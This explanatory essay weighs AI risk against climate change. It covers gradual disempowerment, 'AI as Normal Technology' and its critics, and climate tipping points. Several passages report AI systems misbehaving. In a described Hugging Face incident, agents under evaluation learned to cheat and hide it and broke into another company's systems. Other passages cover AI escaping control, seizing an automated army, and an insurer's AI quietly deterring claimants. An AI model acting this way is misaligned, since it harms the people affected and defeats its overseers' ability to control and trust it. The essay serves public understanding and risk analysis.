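The state is the easiest case to follow. Suppose a government raises 100 billion euros a year, 84 billion from taxes on work and 16 billion from taxes on company profits. A month-long general strike costs it at least 7 billion, or 7% of annual revenue, so it has a strong reason to keep workers reasonably content. Then AI takes over most jobs and the economy grows. Revenue doubles to 200 billion, but only 12 billion comes from taxes on work. The same strike now costs 1 billion, or 0.5% of revenue. The government could afford to treat everyone better than before, but it would lose far less revenue if it treated them badly and they went on strike.

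Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, whose governments rely on oil or similar income instead of taxing their citizens. People there take less part in politics, and rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. Profits from AI could put other governments in the same position.

Besides tax, a government needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order, and officials, who can use their judgement when they apply a rule. AI could replace them too. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," Duvenaud says. His example of this leverage is the Canadian truckers who objected to a vaccine requirement during the pandemic, drove to the capital and honked for weeks. In an automated economy, he says, nobody will have a big truck to park there.

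Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would solve the economic problem by making people more dependent on the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would instead live on its payments, so they would lose leverage over the government while it gained leverage over them.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who strongly agrees with their conclusion, doubts that taxation matters so much. He argues in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that ordinary people have a say because the system needs them and they can refuse to work or rebel. His argument would still hold if the link between taxes and democracy turned out to be weak.

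Norway is a partial counterexample to the idea that a government must turn against its people once it stops depending on their taxes. Duvenaud contrasts it with Saudi Arabia. Both have great oil wealth, but Norway had a strong democratic government that could commit itself to sharing the money. However, Norway still needs its people to staff its hospitals and army, so it doesn't show what would happen if the state no longer needed them at all.

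### A likeness to climate change the authors do not draw

The likeness to climate change, which goes beyond speed, is an inference from how Kulveit and colleagues' argument works. They don't make the comparison themselves. When Duvenaud explains why people might see the problem coming and still fail to stop it, he talks about the world wars and about companies that grow more bureaucratic every year.

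With both climate change and AI, people do the damage by following ordinary local incentives. A commuter who drives to work gets there on time, but her exhaust adds to warming that affects everyone. Similarly, when a company replaces its accounts department with AI, it keeps the savings and everyone shares the small loss of human influence. Neither the commuter nor the company wants the total result, and no single culprit causes it.

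Restraint disadvantages anyone who tries it alone. A country that cuts its emissions pays for the whole cut but receives only a small share of the benefit. Similarly, a country that keeps human officials and officers instead of replacing them with AI bears the expense and risks falling behind rivals that replace theirs.

People may also recognise the problem late. *Gradual Disempowerment* includes a simplified model, inspired by the work of the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which AI steadily takes over human tasks. Wages rise for years, then collapse before automation is complete. A politician who called for restraint while wages were rising would be asking voters to give up a pay rise.

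The comparison fails when people try to respond. Warming can strain a government, but it doesn't take away anyone's vote, so a parliament that acts late can still tax fuel and close power stations. In gradual disempowerment, people lose the power they hold through parliament, voting and the press, so the longer they wait, the less they can do. "Gradual Disempowerment" says the process may undermine the usual ways societies correct their course.

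Climate change is also much easier to measure, because scientists have thermometers for temperature but no agreed way to measure human influence. Some of the authors have been working on a "Gradual Disempowerment Index", and Duvenaud once suggested that it could track the rate of sexually transmitted diseases. A sharp fall might mean that people had become too isolated to meet each other, or that public health had improved. Even a reassuring measure can mislead people, he says, just as daily feeding misleads a turkey about the farmer's intentions.

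### Earlier versions of the idea

Christiano is now known for warning of a takeover within three years, but in 2019 he argued that a sudden loss of control was unlikely. In his essay from that year, *What failure looks like*, he wrote that machine learning would make people better at getting "what we can measure", and that this could cause a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Kulveit and colleagues quote the essay as a forerunner of their own.

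A hospital that trains an AI to raise patient satisfaction scores will get higher scores. Patients' health is harder to measure, so the training does less to improve it. If every institution does the same, the published figures will all improve while the things people cared about get worse.

In a less gradual part of his essay, Christiano also argued that training can produce systems that tend to expand their own influence, and that these could come to dominate and then cause sudden breakdowns. This would be a slow process that ends abruptly, as with Kasirzadeh's trigger.

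Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, developed the economic side. In 2020 he and David Krueger, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, urged researchers to study the side effects of many AI systems interacting. In 2023, Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which companies automate their operations to work faster and prefer to deal with other automated companies because they are faster too. Eventually the companies trade with each other and need no human workers or customers. They then have no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and people haven't been able to agree on when to slow the process down.

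In 2024 Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, war or some combination of them. He placed most of that risk between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. This is one person's judgement, but it shows that someone who expects a gradual loss of control can still expect it to happen soon.

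### "Gradual" can mean a few years

The word "gradual" in "gradual disempowerment" contrasts the scenario with a takeover that lasts hours or months, but the process need not be slow by the standards of politics or climate. thezvi compares the word to the phrase "slow takeoff", which AI researchers sometimes use for a change that takes only a few years. Benjamin Todd, who summarised the paper in a thread that thezvi discusses, thought gradual disempowerment could happen over five to ten years, which is one or two full terms of a British parliament.

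People may also lose control well before they notice the worst effects. The researcher who posts as Davidad estimated, in remarks that thezvi quotes, that human extinction was probably still 10 to 20 years away because robots are hard to build, but that an irrecoverable loss of control could come in one to five years. thezvi describes the time in between as "drawing dead", a poker term for still being in a hand that no remaining card can win. thezvi finds Davidad's range plausible and thinks it possible that humanity has already passed the point of no return.

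Others who accept the argument imagine a slower version. Duvenaud thinks people might have a long, comfortable period in which they have little influence but nobody has much reason to take what they have left. He expects the frightening part to come once the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. The popular image of climate change as a matter of decades therefore fits some forecasts of gradual loss much better than others.

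### Would people notice, and could they stop it?

The most natural objection is that people would notice they were losing influence and act to stop it. Democracies have regulated powerful industries before, and here they would have years to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that the early years could look like success. People might have more money than ever, with less crime and better public services. Ministers would still make decisions in name, but they would rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and explain what the laws meant. Voters might see nothing to complain about when they compared their lives with the past.

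Even if people do notice the danger, they may struggle to contain it. The paper proposes measures such as human oversight of important decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but says limits on AI would probably serve mostly as stopgaps. The more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that keep the rules may lose out to those that don't. thezvi argues that people who think the world can't agree to pause AI development should not expect it to agree to limit AI's use, which is harder because it involves every firm and every person who wants to get something done.

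How far competition would push governments is an open question, and researchers have produced models with conflicting results. At a workshop Duvenaud helped organise, one speaker argued that rivalry between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another participant had written a reply with a model in which two great powers, if they are the only ones, can settle into a stable arrangement where both still spend heavily on welfare. Wiblin isn't sure that geopolitical rivalry will be fierce enough to force a prime minister to take away people's political freedom, especially while the people still have substantial wealth and an interest in defending their rights.

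A better reason for hope, and the biggest one according to Duvenaud, is that people could use AI to protect their influence. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems do what their users want, so people could ask them which policies would protect human influence and how to organise in support of those policies. Duvenaud worries that people may all receive the same good advice and still fail to coordinate, just as everyone could see the First World War coming and still failed to prevent it. He also worries that a government may not let citizens have an AI that is truly loyal to them, because it could help them organise against the government. He expects the state to keep the full version and give everyone else a restricted one.

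thezvi sees some promise in a related plan, which is to build a trustworthy superintelligence first and then ask it how to prevent gradual disempowerment. The plan fails if people take irreversible steps before they ask, such as making very powerful AI available to everyone. Duvenaud himself says it isn't clear whether better coordination or stronger competition will win in the long run. That is a much weaker claim than the paper's abstract might lead a reader to expect, and probably a fairer one.

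### Is it bad to lose power while getting richer?

If everyone ends up with more money and better services, it isn't obvious that losing influence is a catastrophe. *Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the world, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. It calls even the comfortable version "an enormous loss of human potential", because people could no longer direct resources towards the things they cared about. Readers who care mainly about how well people live may disagree.

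Duvenaud's favourite precedent, the English aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution, can support either side. Beforehand, the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs who were about to overtake them. They still missed out on most of the new wealth and, as he understands it, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Ownership didn't keep them in charge, and he uses this to answer people who think humans will be safe because they will own the AI.

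Few people regard the decline of the English aristocracy as a tragedy. The country as a whole became much richer, and the aristocrats' descendants have medicine and comforts that no duke had in 1750. If humanity's decline went as well as the aristocracy's, it would seem strange to call it an existential catastrophe.

In his response to the paper, which thezvi answers at length, the economist Tyler Cowen says that a single person already has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against him, yet societies hardly ever unite against anyone but extreme criminals. He expects AI systems to be just as divided, with Chinese systems unlikely to collude with American ones, so he thinks checks and balances will last. He also asks when humans were ever in control.

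thezvi replies that the argument never depended on collusion. If every company and government has to let its AI act freely or lose to those that do, people drop out of the decisions one at a time, and no AI has to plan it. He agrees that nobody has ever been in charge of civilisation as a whole. This was tolerable, he says, because the things that succeeded usually needed people and therefore had to offer them something.

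The same reply applies to the aristocrats. They lost power to other human beings, in a country where the law still protected them and they were still useful to the economy. Pensioners are a closer comparison, since many of them do no paid work and still live well. But they vote, and the workers who support them expect to need the same support in old age. In the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues fear, no human workers remain who would have that reason to support others.

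Duvenaud concedes that this is one of the fuzzier parts of the story. Keeping humans comfortable forever might take very little, and Wiblin suggests that machines could leave Earth to people and get their resources from space. Duvenaud compares humans to a monkey in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the forest, but if the city grows one house at a time, someone living next to the last trees will eventually want a bigger garden. The monkey's survival depends on whether anyone can promise, on behalf of the whole city, to leave the forest alone.

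People also disagree about values, and no forecast can settle that disagreement. Some think future AIs could have lives worth caring about, and that a world run by them might be good even if humans had little part in it. Duvenaud puts the chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100 at 70% to 80%. He says his figure would probably be only 5% or 10% if he thought a world of flourishing competition were valuable in itself, so most of his pessimism comes from his view of what would count as a good outcome.

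### A sudden takeover could come first

Most people who believe in gradual disempowerment don't deny that a sudden takeover could happen. thezvi calls gradual disempowerment the baseline only "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first", and says humanity would be lucky to survive long enough to face it. Anyone who agrees with him can accept the whole argument for the slow danger and still think the climate comparison leaves out the more urgent one.

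Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that he thinks the most likely future is a period of gradual loss followed by something faster, such as a coup or an AI system that escapes control. He thinks the gradual loss has already begun in a few small ways.

A country could spend ten years automating its army for sensible reasons and then lose control of it in a day, because the automation would make a coup easier. Today, somebody who announces on the radio that he is the new president has to persuade many commanders and soldiers to go along with him, and any of them might refuse. People can also phone soldiers they know and ask whether his claim is true. With an army of robots, he would need only the access codes, and nobody outside a small group could tell who was in charge.

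Climate scientists also describe gradual pressure that ends in an abrupt change, and Kasirzadeh cites their work on tipping points as an example of the method she uses. The comparison fits her hypothesis well if the listener thinks of an ice sheet that melts slowly for years and then becomes impossible to save, but badly if the listener thinks of summers getting a little hotter and people buying air conditioners.

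The two dangers call for different defences. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for the decisive kind, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans, much as governments try to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For the accumulative kind, she wants many regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. Duvenaud, who has worked on the acute dangers at Anthropic, says AI companies' safety commitments mostly cover those. He says a single company mostly can't fix the slower ones, though it can publish data on how people use its systems. He thinks research on both gets far too little investment and that the shortfall is worse for the slow dangers, though he says progress on those is much harder.

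## The case that AI harm will be gradual and manageable

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They predict that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. If they are right, a listener who takes the climate comparison to mean decades of damage that society can adapt to has understood the danger fairly well.

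Narayanan and Kapoor don't promise that the change will be pleasant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In their original essay, they warn of mass surveillance, inequality and weaker democracies, and recall the harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. They say this concern roughly matches Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk. Her account relies heavily on attackers, such as the hackers who black out three continents, while Narayanan and Kapoor worry about firms and governments that use AI for their ordinary purposes. They also think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

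### Why better AI takes decades to change the economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between AI methods, applications and adoption. A language model is a method, a product that uses it to check contracts is an application, and adoption happens when lawyers change how they work to use the product. Methods can improve suddenly, but applications take longer, and adoption takes longer still. They think AI does most of its good and harm once people deploy it, so rapid progress in the laboratory need not lead to equally rapid effects elsewhere.

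Factories took decades to adapt to electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power did little for productivity. The gains came when owners rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also required new ways of hiring, training and organising workers.

The need for safety also slows AI development and adoption. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars learn in a similar loop, in which better driving gives access to harder roads, which supply better data. But that loop has taken more than two decades because mistakes on a road can kill people. Hospitals learned caution from a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate when its maker, Epic, tested it, but it missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on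 whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Adoption can also look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are two years old and reflect the use of much weaker systems.

Critics doubt that the past is a good guide to AI. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario), disputes six of the essay's claims, starting with the claim that AI will spread slowly. An AI that did the work of engineers and managers might redesign a factory around itself, which an electric motor couldn't do. The journalist Derek Thompson similarly argues that cars changed the world but "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

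Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so even a very capable system has to learn it on the job. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit. They allow that AI might speed up AI research without bound, but expect its role there to grow gradually. They deny, in the subtitle of a follow-up essay listed in their *At a glance*, that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. If they are right, AI has no tipping point of the kind Dahlgren had in mind when he compared AI to the climate.

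### Preparing for harm instead of restricting AI

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to reduce the damage it does. They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on publishing models for anyone to download.

"AI as Normal Technology" uses fraudulent emails to argue that the main defenses against misuse should sit outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, so a developer who tries to block fraud inside the model will block honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. The equivalent defenses against bioweapons are screening orders for synthetic biology materials and tracking access to dangerous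 ones.

Resilience is most like adapting to climate change, and nonproliferation is most like cutting emissions. On this view, someone who learned from Al Gore to distrust adaptation would draw the wrong policy from the climate comparison, even if they had the right idea of the pace. Resilience still requires acting early, just as a town has to build a sea wall before the flood.

The case against nonproliferation is partly practical. The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the core techniques of AI are widely known. Controls might therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability by a few months. To gain more time, governments would need growing power over what people may build and publish. The essay cites the United States' past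 attempt to restrict encryption software, which included a criminal investigation into a programmer who released some. The government later backed down, and encryption became the foundation of online banking.

Most of what Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether or not they are right about AI. But they also favour open release of models, to prevent a few companies from holding all the power, and they concede that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

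### What they changed in 2026

Their May essay replied to Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but not about danger. They explain that they never based their argument about misuse on slow adoption, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for others to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new model to attack a hospital in the week the model is released, even if the hospital needs ten years to reorganise itself around AI.

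Safety from misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. The early internet favoured attackers for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Defenders later caught up by improving software, rewarding people who reported flaws, and using automated tools that anyone could download and that had long been far better than any human at finding flaws. The essay predicts that AI will eventually help defenders in the same way, but that the transition will not be smooth and will put places such as schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

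After the Hugging Face incident and others like it, many security specialists blamed ordinary negligence. Johnson (2026) reports in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that some experts think companies and governments can largely control the risks with familiar security measures and policies. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but they add that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem and that agents may soon make large-scale cyberattacks common.

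They also admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking. The first admission matters most for the climate comparison. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, so the decades that offices and hospitals take to adopt AI offered no protection. Slow adoption remains a reasonable argument about jobs, but it has little bearing on misuse or on accidents inside a laboratory.

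Kapoor and Narayanan think their "continuity hypothesis" still holds, because the rogue behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. The incidents do support this claim, but it is more about whether people will get a warning than about how fast the danger will grow. The record also includes only the incidents that people discovered. An agent that hid its tracks well would be missing from it, so the clumsiness of the known cases is weaker evidence than it looks.

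After the incidents, they proposed firmer measures than the phrase "normal technology" might suggest. They want to make AI companies liable for what their agents do, increase funding for research into control, and set standards for how the companies run themselves. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up with capability if people make these investments.

### What the Breakthrough Journal says about climate and AI

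*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, also arrives at modest policies, but through different reasoning. The title refers to the habit of stating one's "p(doom)", the probability one assigns to AI ending in catastrophe. The two writers say they have no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating what they regard as the environmental movement's apocalyptic claims about technology from the real risks of problems such as climate change.

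They compare the debates over AI and climate change, and don't predict that harm from AI will build up as slowly as warming does. They count climate change as a real risk, but they learned from environmental disputes to distrust precise-looking estimates of catastrophe and to ask what steps would lead to it. They argue that when people do this, new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the remedies are less sweeping than either people who are alarmed or their critics expect.

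They apply this to the Hugging Face incident. During training, undetected cheating earned the models a reward, so they learned to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and an almost unlimited computing budget, confined them poorly and switched off safeguards that it uses in its commercial products. Human hackers have used many of the agents' methods for decades. On this account, an ordinary precaution at any of several points could have changed the outcome.

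The same approach makes them impatient with some research on extinction. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough potent greenhouse gases to end humanity. Breakthrough Journal argues that an AI that could secretly take over that much industry could also make more warheads. It also argues that extinction is the wrong test, since a nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would be unthinkable even if humanity survived.

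Nuclear war is an old risk, but it could do its damage quickly, so the essay better supports the idea that people can manage AI than the idea that its harms will be gradual.

Its reassurance also depends on companies maintaining reasonable safeguards, and Kapoor and Narayanan had been too confident that they would. The writers find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with such safeguards, and they compare the alarming tests to test flights, which push a prototype until something fails. But a prototype normally flies where a crash will hurt few bystanders, and these agents got into another company's systems. Tracing known pathways also works better for risks that have precedents, which may be part of why new risks look old when studied this way.

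### An insurer hands its decisions to AI

An imaginary insurance company shows where Narayanan and Kapoor part from Kulveit and colleagues, who also expect slow change.

The company receives 1,000 claims a day and employs 50 people, who settle 20 each. In the first year, AI recommends a decision on every claim and a person makes the final decision. In the second year, AI settles the 600 simplest claims alone, and the company needs only 20 people for the rest. By the fifth year, AI settles 900 claims and five people settle the other 100. AI also sets prices and drafts the company's procedures.

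In the third year the AI begins to pay claims it should refuse. The company loses money every day, so it soon notices, checks a sample of decisions and requires a person to approve large payments. Narayanan and Kapoor predict this kind of correction. They think badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business, and that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well on lesser ones. They also expect more and more human work to consist of instructing AI and checking what it does, so some of the former claims staff would become auditors.

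The outcome is different if the mistake makes money. For example, an AI might start asking customers for documents a second time because many of them then give up. Profits rise, and no manager has a commercial reason to look closely. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on regulators and courts here, since they accept that markets fail when a company's poor safety mostly harms others. They point out that regulation ended similar races to the bottom in meatpacking, mining and aviation.

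If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that outside correction weakens over the same five years. Rival insurers do the same thing and cut their prices, so a company that stops will lose customers. The regulator now uses AI to read the insurers' reports and has lost the staff who could have questioned the AI's summaries. The insurers spend part of their profits on lobbying. Even a company that wanted to switch the AI off would struggle, because its five remaining claims handlers can settle only 100 claims a day, and 18,000 claims would pile up in a month of 20 working days.

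Some sceptics of extinction risk treat slowness as a safeguard. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI could not do without people until machines ran everything from mines to power stations. They wrote that the path there would be long, and that each major step would be a "natural checkpoint for human intervention". They concluded that extinction by AI did not deserve the same priority as climate change. But a checkpoint helps only if somebody there has a reason to stop and the power to do so. The insurer passes a checkpoint every year, and each time it has a sensible reason to continue.

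### Does slow mean manageable?

*AI as Normal Technology* contains a good counterexample to its own optimism. Critics have blamed social media algorithms, which are a kind of AI, for many social ills over the years. There was plenty of time to act, but competition pushed companies towards more aggressive feeds and regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with driverless cars. Of the four companies they consider, Waymo was the most careful and did best, while Cruise and Uber's unit failed partly over safety. Four companies are a small sample, but there is a plausible explanation for the contrast. When a car hits someone, everybody knows which company to blame, whereas researchers still disagree about what social media does to people.

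They expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media. The insurer's profitable mistake is closer to social media, because a customer who gives up on a claim may never learn that the AI was at fault. Slow harm is therefore easier to manage when people can see who caused it, but a gradual loss of influence over the economy and the state would be very hard to trace to anyone.

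*AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's impacts are gradual, at least at first, it doesn't follow that AI is like earlier technologies. It adds that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, though for nearly the opposite reason, which is that an abnormal technology makes strong defences more urgent.

The essay also describes what Narayanan and Kapoor consider the median outcome, which doesn't settle how much to worry about worse ones, just as people who don't expect a fire still insure their homes. They reply that catastrophic misalignment is a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could establish whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. But measuring the asteroid didn't make an impact more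 likely, whereas some of the evidence about AI may come only from building more capable systems, which may create the very risk that researchers want to measure.

The essay excludes military AI because it involves secret capabilities and deserves separate study. This is a large exception, since nothing in the essay rules out a country automating its army over ten years and then losing control of it in a day, as Duvenaud fears.

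Those who expect gradual, manageable harm can best reply that the alternatives also need capable institutions. Licences for powerful AI, or a ban on open models, would require governments to cooperate more closely than they ever have, and a single leak or technical advance could make the controls ineffective. Such measures would also concentrate AI in the hands of a few companies and officials, a reasonable concern for anyone who fears that citizens will lose their leverage over the state.

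But resilience depends on legislators, agencies, hospitals and software firms all acting, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American federal government is not known for doing this well. As of May 2026, they could not point to any concrete federal action, even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. They warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience now, events may force them into drastic measures that cost more and work less well.

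## The case for correcting or replacing the comparison

Some of people's beliefs about climate change are wrong, and a speaker who compares AI to it could start by correcting them. She could also pick a different comparison, or explain the danger from AI without one.

Governments partly share the popular view of climate change. Milkoreit and Willcock (2025), in *Governance of Earth System Tipping Points*, write that most climate policies and laws treat the change as "incremental and reversible". "Reversible" is less accurate than "incremental".

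### Why stopping emissions does not cool the planet

*Will global warming 'stop' as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?* (Hausfather, 2021) explains that warming will probably more or less stop once carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, when people add no more to the air than they remove. One common correction to the comparison is therefore mistaken. It relies on the claim, which news reports often repeat, that past emissions have already locked in decades of further warming, whatever anyone does now. That claim came from models that held the amount of carbon dioxide in the air constant, which would require people to keep emitting about 30% as much as they did in 2021.

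The ocean takes up over 90% of the extra heat trapped by carbon dioxide. If people stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the ocean would keep warming and draw less heat from the air, which would push surface temperatures up. Plants, soils and oceans would also go on absorbing carbon dioxide emitted earlier, which would push temperatures down. These two effects can cancel out, leaving the surface about as hot as it was when emissions stopped.

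The two effects cancel by chance, and perhaps not exactly. In 18 climate models, the temperature change 50 years after emissions stopped ranged from about 0.3°C of cooling to 0.3°C of warming, with an average close to zero. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) also gives zero as its best estimate. *The Zero Emissions Commitment and climate stabilization* (2023) warns that the models may leave out slow changes in the deep ocean and the ice sheets.

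The planet would stop getting hotter, but it would stay hot for centuries. Some of the carbon dioxide would remain in the air for tens of thousands of years. The sea would also keep rising, because ice sheets respond slowly to heat. Hausfather cites estimates that at least 80 centimetres of further rise is already unavoidable.

A speaker could point out that if every company stopped training new AI models tomorrow, the models already released or stolen would still exist. Warming would roughly stop where it is if people stopped causing it, but an AI system that had escaped control could go on gathering resources after its makers had stopped work.

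### Two tipping points

Once a system passes a tipping point, the change keeps itself going. *Global warming above 1.5C could trigger 'multiple' tipping points* (Tandon, 2022) reports on a review that identified 16 parts of the climate system where this could happen. Two of the best understood, coral reefs and the Greenland ice sheet, change at very different speeds.

Nearly a billion people depend on warm-water coral reefs. The corals depend on algae that live inside them, and in a marine heatwave they expel the algae and turn white, or bleach. Most recover if they have enough time before the next heatwave, but as the sea warms, heatwaves come too often. Global Tipping Points' *Case Studies* puts the threshold for reefs between 1°C and 1.5°C of global warming, with a central estimate of 1.2°C. The world has already passed that estimate, and between 2023 and 2025 over 80% of reefs experienced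 enough heat to bleach. The second Global Tipping Points Report, by 160 scientists, therefore concludes that the reefs are now passing their tipping point, according to Stockholm Resilience Centre (2025).

The reef specialists say that each bleaching event does more damage than the last and that some reefs decline faster than others. But they also say that small refuges may survive, and that bringing warming back below 1.2°C could save more.

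Greenland's ice is so thick that its surface is high up, where the air is cold. As the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Below a certain height, the ice sheet will keep shrinking even if global warming stops. Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues (2025), in *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks*, put the warming threshold for this between 0.8°C and 3.4°C. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C, which is within that range, so nobody can tell whether it has already crossed the threshold.

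The Greenland ice sheet holds enough water to raise the sea by about seven metres, but its collapse would take between 1,000 and 10,000 years. Even at the faster rate, the sea would rise by an average of about seven millimetres a year. Growing the ice back could take tens of thousands of years and require less greenhouse gas in the air than before the Industrial Revolution.

### How long "abrupt" takes

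Climate scientists call a change abrupt if it happens within decades. An AI takeover that took three months would be 120 times as fast as a change that took 30 years, and at least 4,000 times as fast as the loss of Greenland's ice. Even a listener who understands climate tipping points may therefore greatly overestimate how much time there would be to respond.

Some climate changes could happen faster than people expect. The IPCC does not rule out two metres of sea-level rise by 2100 and five metres by 2150, according to 10 New Insights in Climate Science. Abrams and colleagues say a monsoon could collapse extremely fast, perhaps too fast for people to adapt, though they consider the evidence for monsoon tipping points limited.

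Assessments of the Atlantic currents that bring heat to Europe show how easily the word "abrupt" can confuse people. A review for the UK government, completed in late 2023, concludes with medium confidence that the currents will not collapse abruptly this century. Global Tipping Points does not rule out that the currents have already passed a tipping point. Both could be right, because a system can pass its tipping point many decades before it collapses.

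A corrected comparison is useful for explaining how people can lose something before they notice any great harm, as in gradual disempowerment or Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

The climate comparison suits a sudden AI takeover less well. When a slow system such as the deep ocean crosses its threshold, people may still save it if they bring the temperature back down soon enough. Abrams and colleagues call this chance "fleeting", but for an ocean current it could last years. If an AI were seizing control over a few weeks, people would not have that long to change their minds.

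Abrams and colleagues also describe a less familiar kind of tipping point that is closer to what Christiano fears. Some systems can absorb a large change if it comes slowly, but fail if the same change comes fast. For example, rapid warming might shut down the Atlantic currents at a lower temperature than slow warming would. Courts and parliaments might likewise fail if AI made ten years of progress in one, even though they could have coped with the same progress over a decade.

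A tipping point in ocean currents is probably the best climate comparison for a fast danger, but few listeners have heard of it. Someone with 30 seconds on the radio would need all of that time to explain it. Experiments would also have to show whether talk of tipping points makes people act sooner or give up.

### Ord's contrast between nuclear and climate risk

Toby Ord's comparison of nuclear weapons with climate change, quoted in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, helps to explain why neither is a very good model for AI. He contrasts how suddenly and how surely the two dangers do harm, where they came from, and who controls them. Nuclear weapons came from a scientific breakthrough that nobody predicted, whereas climate change comes from centuries of growth in the use of old technologies. A few powerful actors control nuclear weapons, but everyone in the world contributes to warming.

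AI resembles climate change in some ways and nuclear weapons in others. Companies improved it largely by scaling up methods they already had, which is more like burning coal than splitting the atom. But a handful of companies and states control the most advanced systems, as with nuclear weapons. Which of the two its harms resemble depends on the scenario. A sudden takeover, like a nuclear war, might never happen, but the smaller harms that Kasirzadeh worries about have already begun, as warming has.

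Comparing AI risk to nuclear war instead of climate change makes the danger sound faster, but it also changes the listener's idea of who is responsible and whether any harm is certain.

### Four substitutes

Nuclear war, nuclear winter, dangerous research on viruses and an approaching comet each suggest a different pace, warning and room to adapt.

| | Pace | Warning | Room to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
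| Nuclear war | Hours | Perhaps a political crisis, then minutes | Very little |
| Nuclear winter | A short war, then years of cold | The war itself | Some, through food stores and hardier crops |
| Gain-of-function research | Years of laboratory work, then an outbreak that grows within weeks | Earlier accidents, then first cases that doctors may miss | A good deal, through quarantine and later vaccines |
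| The comet in *Don't Look Up* | One impact, about six months after astronomers find it | Complete, and anyone can check it | None, unless people deflect it first |

#### Nuclear war and nuclear winter

In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth describes three of the older images that people can use when they compare AI to nuclear weapons. In 1953 the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other only at the risk of its own life. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol. President Kennedy told the United Nations that everyone lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles, hanging by a thread that an accident could cut at any moment.

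All three images make the disaster sudden, but they differ in what people can do about it. The scorpions can learn to leave each other alone, as the superpowers did for decades. In Schelling's room, either enemy could start a fire by accidentally dropping a match. Kluth thinks the room is closer to the present race between AI companies, and adds that AI that builds better AI is like a match that makes more matches. The petrol in the room also gives the listener a reason to act before anything goes wrong, unlike the usual picture of climate change.

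Kluth admits that the images no longer fit once AI makes its own decisions. The scorpions and the people with matches stand for human beings, who want to survive, and the bomb cannot plan. Deterrence between Washington and Beijing does nothing to restrain an AI that neither government controls, but the images might lead a listener to conclude that AI is safe as long as the two deter each other.

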